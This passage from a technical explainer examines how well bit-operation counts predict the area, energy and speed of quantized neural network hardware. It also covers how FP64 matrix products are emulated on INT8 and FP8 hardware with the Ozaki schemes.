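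How well this works for very narrow numbers depends on the circuit. The sum of 576 one-bit products is at most 576, which fits in 10 bits. A circuit that adds them all at once needs about 566 full adders, or roughly one per MAC, as ACE predicts. A circuit that adds them one at a time updates a 10-bit register 576 times. The full formula's 12 BOP per MAC is closer to that design.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that a chip could perform wide multiplications using only 1-bit hardware. A matrix of 4-bit numbers is the sum of four matrices of 0s and 1s, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively. Multiplying it by a matrix of 8-bit numbers therefore takes 4 × 8 = 32 one-bit matrix multiplications, plus shifts and additions to combine the results.

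The bare product is simple enough to build into training. Van Baalen and colleagues trained a network to learn its own bit widths, with a penalty for the BOP that each extra bit would add. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, their network reached 93.2% accuracy with 0.5% of the BOP of the 32-bit version, which reached 93.1%. They warn that fewer BOP may not make a network faster on particular hardware. Wang, Lu and Blankevoort (2020), in *Differentiable Joint Pruning and Quantization for Hardware Efficiency*, chose BOP as a more general measure because every device has its own quirks and many lack software that supports several widths. Their choice assumes that hardware can do the computations optimally.

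Both counts depend only on width, so they miss savings that come from the choice of values. Multiplying a binary number by 8 shifts its digits three places to the left. If every weight is a power of two, the hardware needs no multipliers, but multiplying a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation still counts as 32 BOP. Freire, Srivallapanondh and colleagues therefore propose counting the additions and shifts that replace each multiplication (*Computational Complexity Optimization of Neural Network-Based Equalizers in Digital Signal Processing*, 2022).

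### One sixty-fourth of a FLOP

Researchers who work on binary networks, in which most weights and activations are either −1 or +1, often count floating-point operations (FLOPs) as usual and each 1-bit operation as 1/64 of a FLOP. *RBCN* (2019) uses this rule and credits it to *Bi-Real Net* (2018), an earlier paper on binary networks.

The rate of 1/64 is based on ordinary processors, which can carry out 64 bitwise operations in parallel, as *Towards Lossless Binary Convolutional Neural Networks Using Piecewise Approximation* (2020) explains. Zhang and colleagues call the rule CPU64 and trace it to a comparison with one 64-bit floating-point operation per cycle. But the networks in question normally use 32-bit numbers, and a 64-bit register holds two of those, so the same reasoning could equally give 1/32.

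Zhang and colleagues extend the rule to wider integers, counting an 8-bit operation as 1/8 of a FLOP and a 4-bit one as 1/16. The count per operation then grows linearly with width, because a register holds half as many numbers when each is twice as wide. The table shows how many times smaller a MAC's count is than at 32 bits under each convention, using the 576-product layer for the full formula.

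| Operand widths | Bare product | Full formula | CPU64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 33 | 16 |
| 2 × 2 | 256 | 64 | 32 |
| 1 × 1 | 1,024 | 90 | 64 |

For 1-bit networks, the full formula is much closer to CPU64 than to the product alone, although the formula was derived from circuits rather than registers.

Published savings can still differ widely. For the binary XNOR-Net version of ResNet-18, Baskin and colleagues give 19.9 billion BOP, a 96-fold saving, while *RBCN* gives 167 million FLOP instead of 1.81 billion, an 11-fold saving. Most of the disagreement again comes from the first layer. A 32-bit first layer would take 129 billion BOP by itself, so the 19.9 billion can't include one. Adding it would raise the total to about 148 billion BOP and reduce the saving to 13-fold.

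### Pruned networks

Researchers also shrink networks by pruning, which means removing weights that contribute little. Removing whole channels reduces the number of MACs. If a layer loses half of its input channels and half of its output channels, it keeps a quarter of its MACs and BOP.

Hawks, Duarte and colleagues (2021), in *Ps and Qs*, removed individual weights instead. Their network identifies sprays of particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, and it has to do so in about a microsecond. For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, after pruning a fraction f of the weights, they count:

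BOP = mn × [(1 − f)·b_a·b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂(n)]

The network has 16 inputs, hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 units, and five outputs, for a total of 4,256 MACs. At 32 bits the formula gives 4,652,832 BOP, which matches the figure Hawks and colleagues report. At 6 bits it gives 226,592, but they report 412,960. The formula gives exactly 412,960 if the inputs to the first layer stay at 32 bits. In that case, the first layer would account for 58% of the BOP with only 24% of the MACs.

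Pruning 80% of the weights in the 6-bit network cut the count by only 54%, to 189,672 BOP, because f applies only to the multiplications. The additions still make up 100,000 BOP, more than half of the total, even though a removed weight leaves no product to add. Hardware that skips the removed weights would save considerably more than the formula gives. Even by this count, the final network has about 25 times fewer BOP than the 32-bit version, and its accuracy is 76.6% compared with 77.0%.

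### One network, several counts

A paper's formula and its reported counts sometimes follow different conventions. *QONNX* (Pappalardo, Umuroglu and colleagues, 2022) presents a file format for quantized networks and a set of example networks. It gives the full formula, but its table lists 59,008 BOP for a 1-bit network with 59,008 MACs, which is the bare product.

The network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by three layers of 64 units and ten outputs. The first layer has 50,176 MACs, and the full formula gives 12.6 BOP for each because log₂(784) is 9.6. The other 8,832 MACs are in layers with 64 inputs and take 9 BOP each. The total is about 712,000 BOP, 12 times the figure in the table.

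The table also lists the network's inputs as 8-bit. If the first layer multiplies 8-bit pixels by 1-bit weights, the bare product is 410,240 BOP and the full formula gives 1.4 million. The same network could therefore have four different counts, the largest 24 times the smallest.

### Counting FP32 as 32 × 32

Most of these savings are relative to an FP32 network, and researchers normally count an FP32 multiplication as 32 × 32 = 1,024 BOP. But FP32 significands have only 24 bits, so the multiplier handles 24 × 24 = 576 partial-product bits. For the 576-product layer, the full formula also includes a 73-bit accumulator, whereas FP32 hardware normally keeps totals in FP32. Freire and colleagues describe BOP as a metric for fixed-point arithmetic, in which values are evenly spaced, but FP32 is a floating-point format.

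Zhang and colleagues did not treat floating-point formats separately, because ACE correlates closely with published energy figures even when those formats are included. This works fairly well for FP32. By Horowitz's figures, an FP32 multiplication uses about 18 times as much energy as an 8-bit integer one. Multiplying the full bit widths gives a ratio of 16, while counting only FP32's significand bits gives 9. The energy used to handle exponents and rounding happens to make up for the smaller multiplier.

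The count works less well for narrower formats. FP16 and BF16 both count as 256 BOP, but in the 7 nm figures that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, a multiplication and an addition together use 500 femtojoules in FP16 and 320 in BF16. The FP8 format E4M3 counts as 64 BOP, the same as INT8, although E4M3 has a much smaller multiplier.

Starting from FP32 also makes the savings look larger than they would from a 16-bit format. Wang and colleagues report that quantization and pruning together cut ResNet-18's BOP by a factor of 53, to about 19 BOP for each MAC in the original network. If the original had used BF16, the saving would have been 13-fold counting each MAC as 16 × 16 BOP, or 3.3-fold counting only BF16's 8-bit significands.

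### How researchers use the metric now

Some researchers now use BOP to choose a bit width for each layer. Jiang and Lyu (2026), in *MiCoPro*, call BOP "widely adopted" for this purpose and define it as the bare product. If weights and activations can each have 4 to 8 bits, a layer has 25 possible combinations and a seven-layer network has about 6 billion. Timing one candidate can take seconds to minutes, so researchers often set a limit on total BOP and search for the most accurate network within it. Jiang and Lyu found only a loose relation between BOP and measured running time, and propose using a model of the target hardware instead.

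Researchers also count bit-operations to compare designs before anyone builds them. In *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Khalid, Freire and colleagues (2026) study networks in which each connection applies a learned curve to its input instead of multiplying it by a single weight. They use the full formula, rounding the accumulator width up to a whole number of bits. For a layer with 16 inputs and 8-bit numbers throughout, an ordinary connection takes 84 BOP. A connection with the cubic curves these networks commonly use takes about 467 BOP, even if the hardware looks up parts of each curve in a table. They also note that hardware with limited resources often caps the accumulator's width, which the main formula does not account for.

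Papers on language models often report the average bits per number instead of bit-operations. *MicroMix* (2025) calculates this average for several methods. QuaRot uses 4-bit numbers with a 16-bit scale for every 128 of them, so its average is 4 + 16/128 = 4.125 bits. Atom keeps 128 channels at 8 bits and the rest at 4. With 4,096 channels and the same kind of scales, its average is 4.25 bits.

Average bits measure storage, so they correspond to linear weighting, and squaring them doesn't always give the correct BOP. If half of a network's multiplications are 4 × 4 bits and the other half are 8 × 8, the average width is 6 bits, but the average multiplication takes 40 BOP, more than the 36 given by squaring 6. The average may also cover only the weights, as in some of the results in *SignRoundV2* (2025). If the activations stay at 16 bits, multiplying one by a 4-bit weight takes 64 BOP, as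 many as multiplying two 8-bit numbers.

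## Do bit-operation counts predict the area, energy and speed of real chips?

Bit-operation counts are a good guide to the area of circuits built for a particular width, and a fair guide to the energy their arithmetic uses. They predict speed much less well. On a chip that supports several widths, halving the width usually doubles the peak speed, whereas a count that grows with the square of the width would predict a factor of four. Actual running times often improve by less than a factor of two. Much of the difference comes from the wires and memory that carry numbers to and from the multipliers, because their load grows only linearly with width.

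### Circuits built for one width

Karbachevsky, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *HCM*, tested the count against chip area. They designed processing engines, each with nine multipliers and the adders to sum their products, which is enough for one 3 × 3 filter. They then used standard chip-design software to work out how much space each engine would take on a 28 nm chip. When weights and activations both had b bits, the area in square micrometres was almost exactly:

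area = 12.4b² + 86b − 14

Karbachevsky and colleagues' formula gives a reduction in area by a factor of 3.1 from 16 bits to 8, and 2.8 from 8 bits to 4. Both are smaller than the factor of about four that they conclude comes from halving the width. Below 7 bits, the formula's linear term, which probably comes from adders and registers, is larger than the squared term.

The full bit-operation formula partly allows for this, because it counts additions. It gives 2,620 BOP for a 16-bit engine, 749 for an 8-bit one and 245 for a 4-bit one, so the count falls by factors of 3.5 and 3.1. The product of the weight and activation bit widths alone would fall by a factor of 4 at each step.

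Karbachevsky and colleagues plotted area against the full bit-operation count for 12 engines, half of which had activations two bits narrower than their weights. A straight line explained 99.9% of the variation in area. This is a weak test, because by their formula a straight line against bit width would explain about 98% of the variation among the engines whose weights and activations had equal widths.

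Their comparison with a rival metric is more informative. The rival weights MACs linearly, multiplying their number by the sum of the two operand widths. For arrays of many engines at widths of 4 to 8 bits, it predicted the area of new designs with an error of 15%, compared with 5% for BOP. BOP's fit was somewhat looser for systolic arrays, a common layout in AI chips in which each engine passes data to its neighbours. It explained 97.5% of the variation among six such designs.

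The count did not predict area or power across number types. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier had about eight times the area of a 32-bit integer one and used ten times the dynamic power, although both count as 1,024 BOP. Some of the gap is probably due to the particular floating-point unit, an open-source design. In Horowitz's figures, the two types of multiplier differ in energy by only about 20%.

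Campos, Mitrevski and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs*, tested the bit-operation count on an FPGA, a chip with logic that engineers can rewire after manufacture. They used the same particle-physics network as Hawks and colleagues and gave every multiplication its own circuit. An FPGA does arithmetic mainly with look-up tables, which are small pieces of general-purpose logic, and DSP blocks, which are ready-made multipliers.

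| Version | BOP | Look-up tables | DSP blocks | Delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,248,032 | 60,272 | 3,602 | 65 ns | 76.9% |
| 8-bit | 281,277 | 54,888 | 671 | 95 ns | 76.5% |
| Mixed, 4 or 5 bits | 182,260 | 34,842 | 154 | 90 ns | 75.8% |

(Campos and colleagues list 4,652,832 BOP for the first version, but that is the count for 32-bit numbers. The circuit uses 16-bit numbers, for which the same formula gives 1,248,032.)

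The mixed version is "Hessian-aware", meaning that it gives more bits to the layers where rounding does the most harm. It has 35% fewer BOP than the 8-bit version and uses 37% fewer look-up tables, so the BOP count predicts look-up table use well here. The prediction is poor between 16 bits and 8, where BOP fall by 77% and look-up tables by only 9%. The design software builds narrow multipliers from look-up tables but switches to DSP blocks at about 11 bits, so most of the saving is in DSP blocks. Both quantized versions are also slower than the 16-bit one, which Campos and colleagues attribute mainly to extra steps that rescale the running totals.

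### Peak speeds on general-purpose chips

Most neural networks run on chips that have to support several number formats. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (Abdolrashidi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip in trillions of operations per second (TOPS). The table's last two columns give the speeds that linear and quadratic weighting would predict from the 8-bit figure.

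| Format | Peak TOPS | Linear prediction | Quadratic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or BF16 | 312 | 312 | 156 |
| INT8 | 624 | 624 | 624 |
| INT4 | 1,248 | 1,248 | 2,496 |
| 1-bit | 4,992 | 4,992 | 39,936 |

The linear prediction is exact every time. But the step from FP16 to INT8 is weak evidence for it, because a quadratic rule based on significand width would also predict a speed-up of about 1.9. The steps between integer formats are a cleaner test, and the quadratic prediction for them is too high by a factor of 2 at 4 bits and 8 at 1 bit.

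Nvidia's 2026 chip, Rubin, doesn't follow any single rule. These are the speeds in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, in thousands of TOPS:

| Format | Peak speed | Relative to FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, inference | 50 (with sparsity) | 2.9 |
| NVFP4, training | 35 | 2 |
| FP8 and FP6 | 17.5 | 1 |
| FP16 and BF16 | 4 | 0.23 |
| TF32 | 2 | 0.11 |
| INT8 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

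FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 in training. It is nearly three times as fast in inference (running a finished network), but that speed is quoted "with sparsity", which normally means it counts some multiplications by zero that the chip skips. FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, slightly more than quadratic weighting predicts. FP6 is no faster than FP8, although it uses a quarter fewer bits.

A chip's speed at a given precision also depends on how much of the chip its designers devote to that precision. INT8 and FP8 numbers have the same width, and an INT8 multiplication needs only four times as many partial-product bits as one in the FP8 format E4M3, but Rubin is 70 times slower in INT8 than in FP8. Nvidia evidently gave INT8 very little of the chip. The factor of 4.4 between BF16 and FP8 may also reflect how Nvidia divided up the chip, so it is poor evidence for quadratic scaling.

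### Why half the width gives only twice the speed

Multiplying 23 by 45 takes four small products: 2 × 4, 2 × 5, 3 × 4 and 3 × 5. If we want only 2 × 4 and 3 × 5, we can multiply as usual but replace the other two products with zeros. The answer is 800 + 15 = 0815, whose left half is 08 and right half is 15.

A twin-precision multiplier does the same in binary. A 32-bit multiplier has 1,024 AND gates, which form four blocks of 16 × 16. One block multiplies the lower halves of the two inputs and another multiplies the upper halves, which gives two separate products. The remaining two blocks would multiply numbers from different pairs, so the circuit suppresses their output. The multiplier therefore completes two 16-bit multiplications per cycle but uses only half of its AND gates.

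*An Efficient Twin-Precision Multiplier* (Själander, Eriksson and Larsson-Edefors, 2004) describes a 16-bit multiplier that can do two 8-bit multiplications at once and needs only 8% more transistors than a conventional one. When both circuits did a single 8-bit multiplication, the twin-precision one used 72% less power and was 15% faster. A multiplier shared between precisions can therefore save a lot of energy on narrow numbers, even though its throughput only doubles.

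The circuit would need four pairs of inputs, or 128 bits, per cycle to complete four separate 16-bit multiplications, but a 32-bit multiplier receives only 64 bits. Its output also has 64 bits, which is enough for the 32-bit products of two 16-bit multiplications. In general, if a chip can deliver W bits to its multipliers per cycle, it can start at most W/(2b) multiplications of b-bit numbers per cycle, so halving b doubles this limit.

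Matrix multiplication can avoid the input limit because it uses each number many times. With two activations and two weights, all four products can be useful, so all four blocks can work on the same 64 bits of input. But the four products then belong to four different totals, so the chip needs twice as many output wires and an accumulator for each total.

*Taxonomy and Benchmarking of Precision-Scalable MAC Arrays under Enhanced DNN Dataflow Representation* (Ibrahim, Mei and Verhelst, 2021) compares 72 designs that can switch between 8, 4 and 2 bits. Each design has 4,096 2-bit multipliers, and multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 16 of them. Some designs keep every multiplier busy at every bit width. Others keep the number of input and output wires fixed and switch off part of the array.

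| Operand width | Products per cycle, all multipliers busy | Input bits needed, when each multiplier gets its own | Products per cycle, fixed wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 256 | 1× | 256 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 2× | 512 |
| 2 × 2 | 4,096 | 4× | 1,024 |

Quadratic gains are therefore possible in hardware that supports several widths. BitFusion, one of the designs that Ibrahim and colleagues classify, achieves them by doubling its input bandwidth at 4 bits and doubling it again at 2 bits. *Bitwise Systolic Array Architecture for Runtime-Reconfigurable Multi-precision Quantized Multiplication on Hardware Accelerators* (2026) notes that this approach suits arrays of multipliers, such as those in AI accelerators, but not a stand-alone multiplier.

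The last column of the table has the same pattern as the A100's integer speeds. Nvidia hasn't published the A100's circuits in enough detail to confirm that wiring is the reason, but the speed of another Nvidia format, TF32, also suggests it. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but their significands have only 11 bits, the same as FP16's. The two formats therefore need multipliers of the same size, yet Rubin is only half as fast in TF32 as in FP16.

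Ibrahim and colleagues found that the 2-bit multipliers used only a small fraction of the energy in each of the 72 designs. Most of the energy went to adding up the products and to the registers that hold inputs and totals. The most efficient designs added neighbouring products immediately, so fewer totals had to move through the rest of the array. All of these results assume a workload that keeps the array fully occupied.

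### Does the weighting change which network is best?

Abdolrashidi and colleagues looked for the bit width that gives the best accuracy for a given amount of computation, using both linear and quadratic weightings. The linear weighting counts a multiplication as 16 for BF16, 8 for INT8 and 4 for INT4, in line with the A100's speeds. The quadratic weighting counts it as 16, 4 and 1, in line with the number of adders in a multiplier. They knew of no hardware that matched the quadratic weighting, and offered their results partly as a reason to build some.

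They trained 36 versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. These covered nine sizes, with between half and twice the usual number of filters per layer, and four precision settings for each size: BF16 throughout, 8 bits throughout, 4 bits throughout, and 4 bits with 8 bits in the first and last layers.

The last setting was the best under both models. Any BF16 network could be replaced by a quantized one that used less compute and was more accurate. The advantage of 4 bits was larger under the quadratic model, where reducing the precision saves more compute per multiplication and so allows a larger network. Doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications. With the same compute as an 8-bit network, a 4-bit network can therefore have about 1.4 times as many filters per layer under the linear model and twice as many under the quadratic one.

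The result is so robust partly because quantization did not reduce accuracy. At the standard size, the BF16 network reached 76.65% on ImageNet, the 8-bit one 77.43%, and the 4-bit one with 8-bit first and last layers 77.09%. Abdolrashidi and colleagues found that the BF16 network had overfitted, learning details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones, and rounding seems to have limited this. The choice of weighting would matter more for a network that loses accuracy at 4 bits. The compute figures are also estimates from the two models, since Abdolrashidi and colleagues did not time the networks on a chip.

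### Measured running times

Yao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *HAWQ-V3*, did time quantized networks. They ran 8-bit, 4-bit and mixed versions of two image networks on an Nvidia T4, a chip that supports both widths. These are some of their results:

| Network | Version | Billion BOP | Speed relative to 8-bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 114 | 1 | 71.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Mixed | 72 | 1.21 | 70.2% |
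| ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 28 | 1.48 | 68.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 247 | 1 | 77.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixed | 154 | 1.23 | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 4-bit | 67 | 1.45 | 74.2% |

Going from 8 bits to 4 cut ResNet-50's BOP by a factor of 3.7 but made it only 1.45 times as fast. Even linear weighting, which predicts a factor of 2, overestimates the speedup here.

Some layers ran no faster at 4 bits, while others ran more than twice as fast. Yao and colleagues explain that operation counts don't account for idle multipliers or time spent waiting for data. Software support for 4-bit numbers was also poor. Computers address memory in units of 8 bits, so the team had to pack eight 4-bit numbers into each 32-bit word and write new code to multiply them.

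Within each network, however, no version with a lower BOP count ran slower than one with a higher count. This held for every version that Yao and colleagues timed, including 17 mixed ones not all shown here. Model size was a worse guide to speed, since one 8.7-megabyte mixed version of ResNet-18 ran faster than another mixed version of 7.9 megabytes. A BOP count can therefore be useful for ranking versions of one network on one chip, even when it greatly exaggerates the differences between them.

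### Operations that the count leaves out

Bit-operation counts normally cover only MACs, but a network also performs element-wise operations, which act on each activation separately. These include batch normalization, which shifts and rescales activations to a standard range, and multiplying a layer's results by a quantization scale. Many quantized networks keep these operations in FP32 to preserve accuracy.

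Neseem, McCullough and colleagues (2024), in *PikeLPN*, used Horowitz's energy figures to estimate the energy used by arithmetic in MobileNetV2, a compact image network. At full precision, MACs account for more than 95% of it. Narrower MACs use less energy, but the element-wise operations stay in FP32 and use as much as before, so with 1-bit MACs they account for up to 89% of the total.

Neseem and colleagues therefore extended ACE, the bare-product metric that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Their version, ACEv2, adds these costs for operations outside the MACs:

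| Operation on an i-bit and a j-bit number | ACEv2 cost |
|---|---|
| Multiplication | i × j − max(i, j) |
| Integer addition | max(i, j) |
| Floating-point addition | 6 × max(i, j) |
| Shifting an i-bit number by up to j places | i × log₂(j) / 5 |

For two n-bit numbers, the first formula gives n² − n, the number of full and half adders in long multiplication. The 6 allows for the extra work of aligning and normalizing floating-point numbers. Neseem and colleagues report a correlation of 0.991 between the values these formulas give and the 45 nm energy figures. For every operation they list, one unit of ACEv2 corresponds to between 3 and 5 femtojoules, so it is a fairly consistent measure of energy across integers and floating point.

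The omission can reverse a comparison. PokeBNN, the network that Zhang and colleagues designed alongside ACE, uses mostly 1-bit MACs. Neseem and colleagues attribute only 4% of the ACEv2 total for its smallest version to MACs. Their network, PikeLPN, uses wider 4- and 8-bit MACs but also quantizes the element-wise operations.

| Network | ACEv2 from MACs | ACEv2 in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
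| PokeBNN-0.5x | 1.4 billion | 33.6 billion | 65.2% |
| PikeLPN-1x | 8.2 billion | 8.5 billion | 67.6% |

Counting MACs alone, PokeBNN looks nearly six times cheaper. With everything included, it costs four times as much as PikeLPN.

Scale factors can account for much of what bit-operation counts leave out. In a 4-bit MobileNetV2, multiplying by one FP32 scale per channel makes up about a third of ACEv2. Using several scales per channel, which reduces rounding errors, raises this to almost half. PikeLPN avoids most of this overhead by using powers of two as scales, as MXFP4 does, so that a simpler shift replaces each multiplication.

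### The cost of moving data

ACEv2 still covers only arithmetic. Neseem and colleagues also give energy figures for moving data on 45 nm hardware. Fetching an 8-bit number from a small on-chip cache takes about 2.5 pJ, 12 times the energy of an 8-bit multiplication. Fetching it from DRAM, the main memory outside the chip, takes 162.5 pJ, about 810 times the energy of the multiplication.

By these figures, fetching one bit from DRAM uses as much energy as roughly 6,500 BOP in an 8-bit multiplier. Baskin and colleagues counted that fetch as one BOP, which greatly understates the energy it uses.

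The energy of a fetch should be roughly proportional to the number of bits. If the network uses each fetched number u times, the energy per multiplication of b-bit numbers is then about:

energy = 0.2 × (b/8)² + (162.5/u) × (b/8) picojoules

The first term is the energy of the multiplication, and the second is its share of the energy of the fetch. If ResNet-18 fetches its weights from DRAM once per image, u is about 150 and the total is 1.28 pJ at 8 bits and 0.59 pJ at 4 bits. Halving the width cuts the total by a factor of 2.2, close to the factor of 2 expected from linear weighting, even though the multiplication itself uses only a quarter as much energy.

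A network must also reuse narrow numbers more before arithmetic dominates. The two terms are equal when the network uses each number about 200 times at 32 bits, 810 times at 8 bits, and 1,600 times at 4 bits. These thresholds would be different on a modern chip but would still rise as the width falls.

Memory limits speed in the same way. Karbachevsky and colleagues calculated how fast one square millimetre of their engines could process a layer of ResNet-18 with ordinary DDR4 memory, which delivers 64 bits 2.4 billion times a second. The table shows the limits set by the engines and by the memory, in billions of operations per second. The memory limits are calculated from the paper's figures for operations per bit transferred, and the 4-bit row extends its example using its area formula.

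| Width | Limit from arithmetic | Limit from memory | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit integer | 392 | 894 | – |
| 16-bit | 1,568 | 1,786 | 4.0 |
| 8-bit | 5,408 | 3,573 | 2.3 |
| 4-bit | about 15,000 | 7,145 | 2.0 |

Going from 32 bits to 16 makes the layer four times as fast, because arithmetic is the bottleneck and four times as many engines fit into the same area. At 8 bits the engines could process data faster than the memory can supply it, and from then on halving the width only doubles the speed. A designer could restore the quadratic gain by using faster memory or keeping more of the data on the chip.

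### When each weighting fits

Quadratic weighting works best for estimating how much circuitry a computation needs, or how much energy its multiplications use, on hardware designed for the computation's bit width. It also requires each number to be reused enough that data movement is a minor part of the total. At 8 bits and below, the count should include additions and element-wise operations, since these do not shrink with the square of the width. For floating-point formats, significand width is usually a better basis for the count than storage width.

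Linear weighting is better for memory and data traffic, for the peak integer speeds of chips like the A100, and for tasks limited by memory. For example, a language model writing text for a single user has to read almost all of its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), and it uses each weight only about once per read. Storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 8 can roughly double the model's speed, however much faster the multiplications become.

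An unweighted count is enough if the hardware runs both widths at the same rate, as Rubin does with FP6 and FP8. It is also enough for a chip with only wide multipliers, where narrow operands save little except memory. None of the three predicts the running time of a particular network on a particular chip reliably enough to replace a measurement.

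## How are wide and narrow operations converted into each other in practice?

People need to convert between widths in at least two settings. Scientists run 64-bit calculations on chips designed for 8-bit arithmetic, where software uses 14 to 36 8-bit multiplications to do one 64-bit multiplication, provided it is part of a large matrix product. The US government also rates chips with different number formats on a single scale for export control, and the law counts one 64-bit operation as eight 8-bit operations.

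### Wide products from narrow ones

Software can build a wide multiplication out of narrow ones by splitting each number into pieces. Karatsuba's method does this with a shortcut that reduces the number of narrow multiplications. Without the shortcut, splitting each number into two halves takes four multiplications, and splitting each into s pieces takes s². This matches the bit-operation count, since one 8 × 8 multiplication is 64 BOP and so are four 4 × 4 ones.

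A fixed wide multiplier is a poor substitute for many narrow ones, although narrow multipliers can replace a wide one with reasonable overhead. FP64, the 64-bit format that most scientific software uses, has a 53-bit significand, so its multiplier needs 53 × 53 = 2,809 AND gates. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes only 64 of them, about 2%. Software can use a few more of the gates by packing several numbers into one operand. For example, 7,003 × 5 = 35,015, which contains both 7 × 5 = 35 and 3 × 5 = 15. But the products have to fit side by side in the result, and 53 bits have room for only three 16-bit products, which leaves 93% of the AND gates doing nothing useful.

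### FP64 on 8-bit hardware

AI chips have made it attractive to build wide operations from narrow ones. *Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) lists the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 as 40 trillion FP64 operations per second and 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second. At those speeds, the chip does about 113 INT8 operations in the time of one FP64 operation, so software that builds an FP64 operation from fewer INT8 operations than that can be faster than the chip's own FP64 circuits.

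The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. It multiplies two FP64 matrices in four steps:

1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that the numbers in it share an exponent.
2. Cut the significands into slices short enough for the narrow hardware.
3. Multiply the slices of one matrix by the slices of the other, as ordinary low-precision matrix products.
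4. Shift the results into position and add them up in FP64.

Some of the slice products can be skipped because an FP64 result keeps only 53 bits. For example, in decimal, 3.14159 and 2.71828 can be split into 31|41|59 and 27|18|28. Adding all nine products of the pieces, each at its place value, gives 8.539721. Leaving out the three smallest (41 × 28, 59 × 18 and 59 × 28) gives 8.539699, which is off by less than three parts in a million. With s slices, the scheme keeps s(s + 1)/2 of the s² products.

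An INT8 number has a sign bit and seven other bits, so each slice holds about 7 bits (*Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs*, 2026). Ozaki and colleagues estimate that results comparable to FP64 take 7 or 8 slices, which means 28 or 36 INT8 products. The survey *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications* (2024) gives a higher range of 8 to 11 slices, or 36 to 66 products.

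The slice products must be exact, so the accumulator's width matters as much as the multiplier's. The product of two 7-bit numbers has at most 14 bits, so a 32-bit integer accumulator can add about 131,000 (2^17) of these products without overflowing. FP16 hardware multiplies wider significands but accumulates in FP32, which has only 24 significand bits. To keep sums of q products exact, Ozaki and colleagues limit each slice to (24 − log₂q)/2 bits. When q is 4,096, the limit is 6 bits, so the FP16 version needs more slices than the INT8 version.

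### Remainders instead of slices

Ozaki scheme II needs only about half as many products. It relies on the fact that a whole number below a certain limit is fully determined by its remainders after division by several numbers, called moduli, that share no factors (the Chinese remainder theorem).

Take 23 × 37 with the moduli 9, 10 and 11. The remainders of 23 are 5, 3 and 1, and those of 37 are 1, 7 and 4. Multiplying them in pairs gives 5, 21 and 4, which leave remainders of 5, 1 and 4. Only one number from 0 to 989 has these three remainders (the limit is 9 × 10 × 11 = 990). To find it, multiply each remainder by a fixed weight that leaves 1 when divided by its own modulus and 0 when divided by the other two:

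5 × 550 + 1 × 891 + 4 × 540 = 5,801

Dividing 5,801 by 990 leaves 851, which is 23 × 37.

Slicing takes so many products because each slice of one number has to be multiplied by the slices of the other. Remainders are multiplied only with others for the same modulus, so each modulus needs one product and the number of products grows linearly with width. The moduli are at most 256, so that the remainders fit in INT8, and each contributes about 7.9 bits. Multiplying two 53-bit integers gives a 106-bit result, and *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (2026) concludes that at least 14 moduli are necessary in principle. Long sums need a few more bits, and Ozaki and colleagues expect 16 moduli to give the full 53 bits of precision.

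Finding the remainders and reconstructing the result would take far more work than it saves for a single multiplication. In a matrix product, though, software can add up the products of remainders first and reconstruct only the totals. For n × n matrices, the conversions take on the order of n² steps and the multiplications n³, so the conversions become a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow.

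Ozaki and colleagues also used FP64 hardware to emulate numbers with four times the precision. For similar accuracy, scheme I took 55 products and scheme II took 22. If the number of products grew only with the square of the precision, it would be 16. Here too the accumulator limits the size of each remainder. To keep a sum of 1,024 products exact in FP64, each remainder can have only about 22 bits, less than half of the 53 available.

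Both schemes now run on even narrower hardware. An FP8 number has too few significand bits to hold a whole remainder, so FP8 versions need several products for each modulus. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) counts 37 FP8 products for one FP64 product with 12 moduli. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) describes an FP4 version that writes integers in base 13.

### Measured speed and accuracy

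On Nvidia's GH200, Ozaki and colleagues used emulation with 14 moduli to multiply matrices of 16,384 rows and columns at 80.2 trillion FP64-equivalent operations per second, compared with 60.9 trillion on the chip's own FP64 hardware. On the RTX 4090, a gaming chip with very little FP64 hardware, emulation was about 16 times as fast as native arithmetic.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, tested scheme II on three newer chips. These are their speeds for matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, in trillions of FP64-equivalent operations per second:

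| Chip | Native FP64 | INT8, 16 moduli | FP8, 12 moduli |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 66.3 | 134.4 | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 36.1 | 126.6 | 66.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 9.1 | 74.2 |

Emulation on the GB300 is 67 times as fast as native FP64, mainly because the chip has so little FP64 hardware. The emulation runs at 74.2 trillion operations per second, only about twice the native FP64 speed of the B200.

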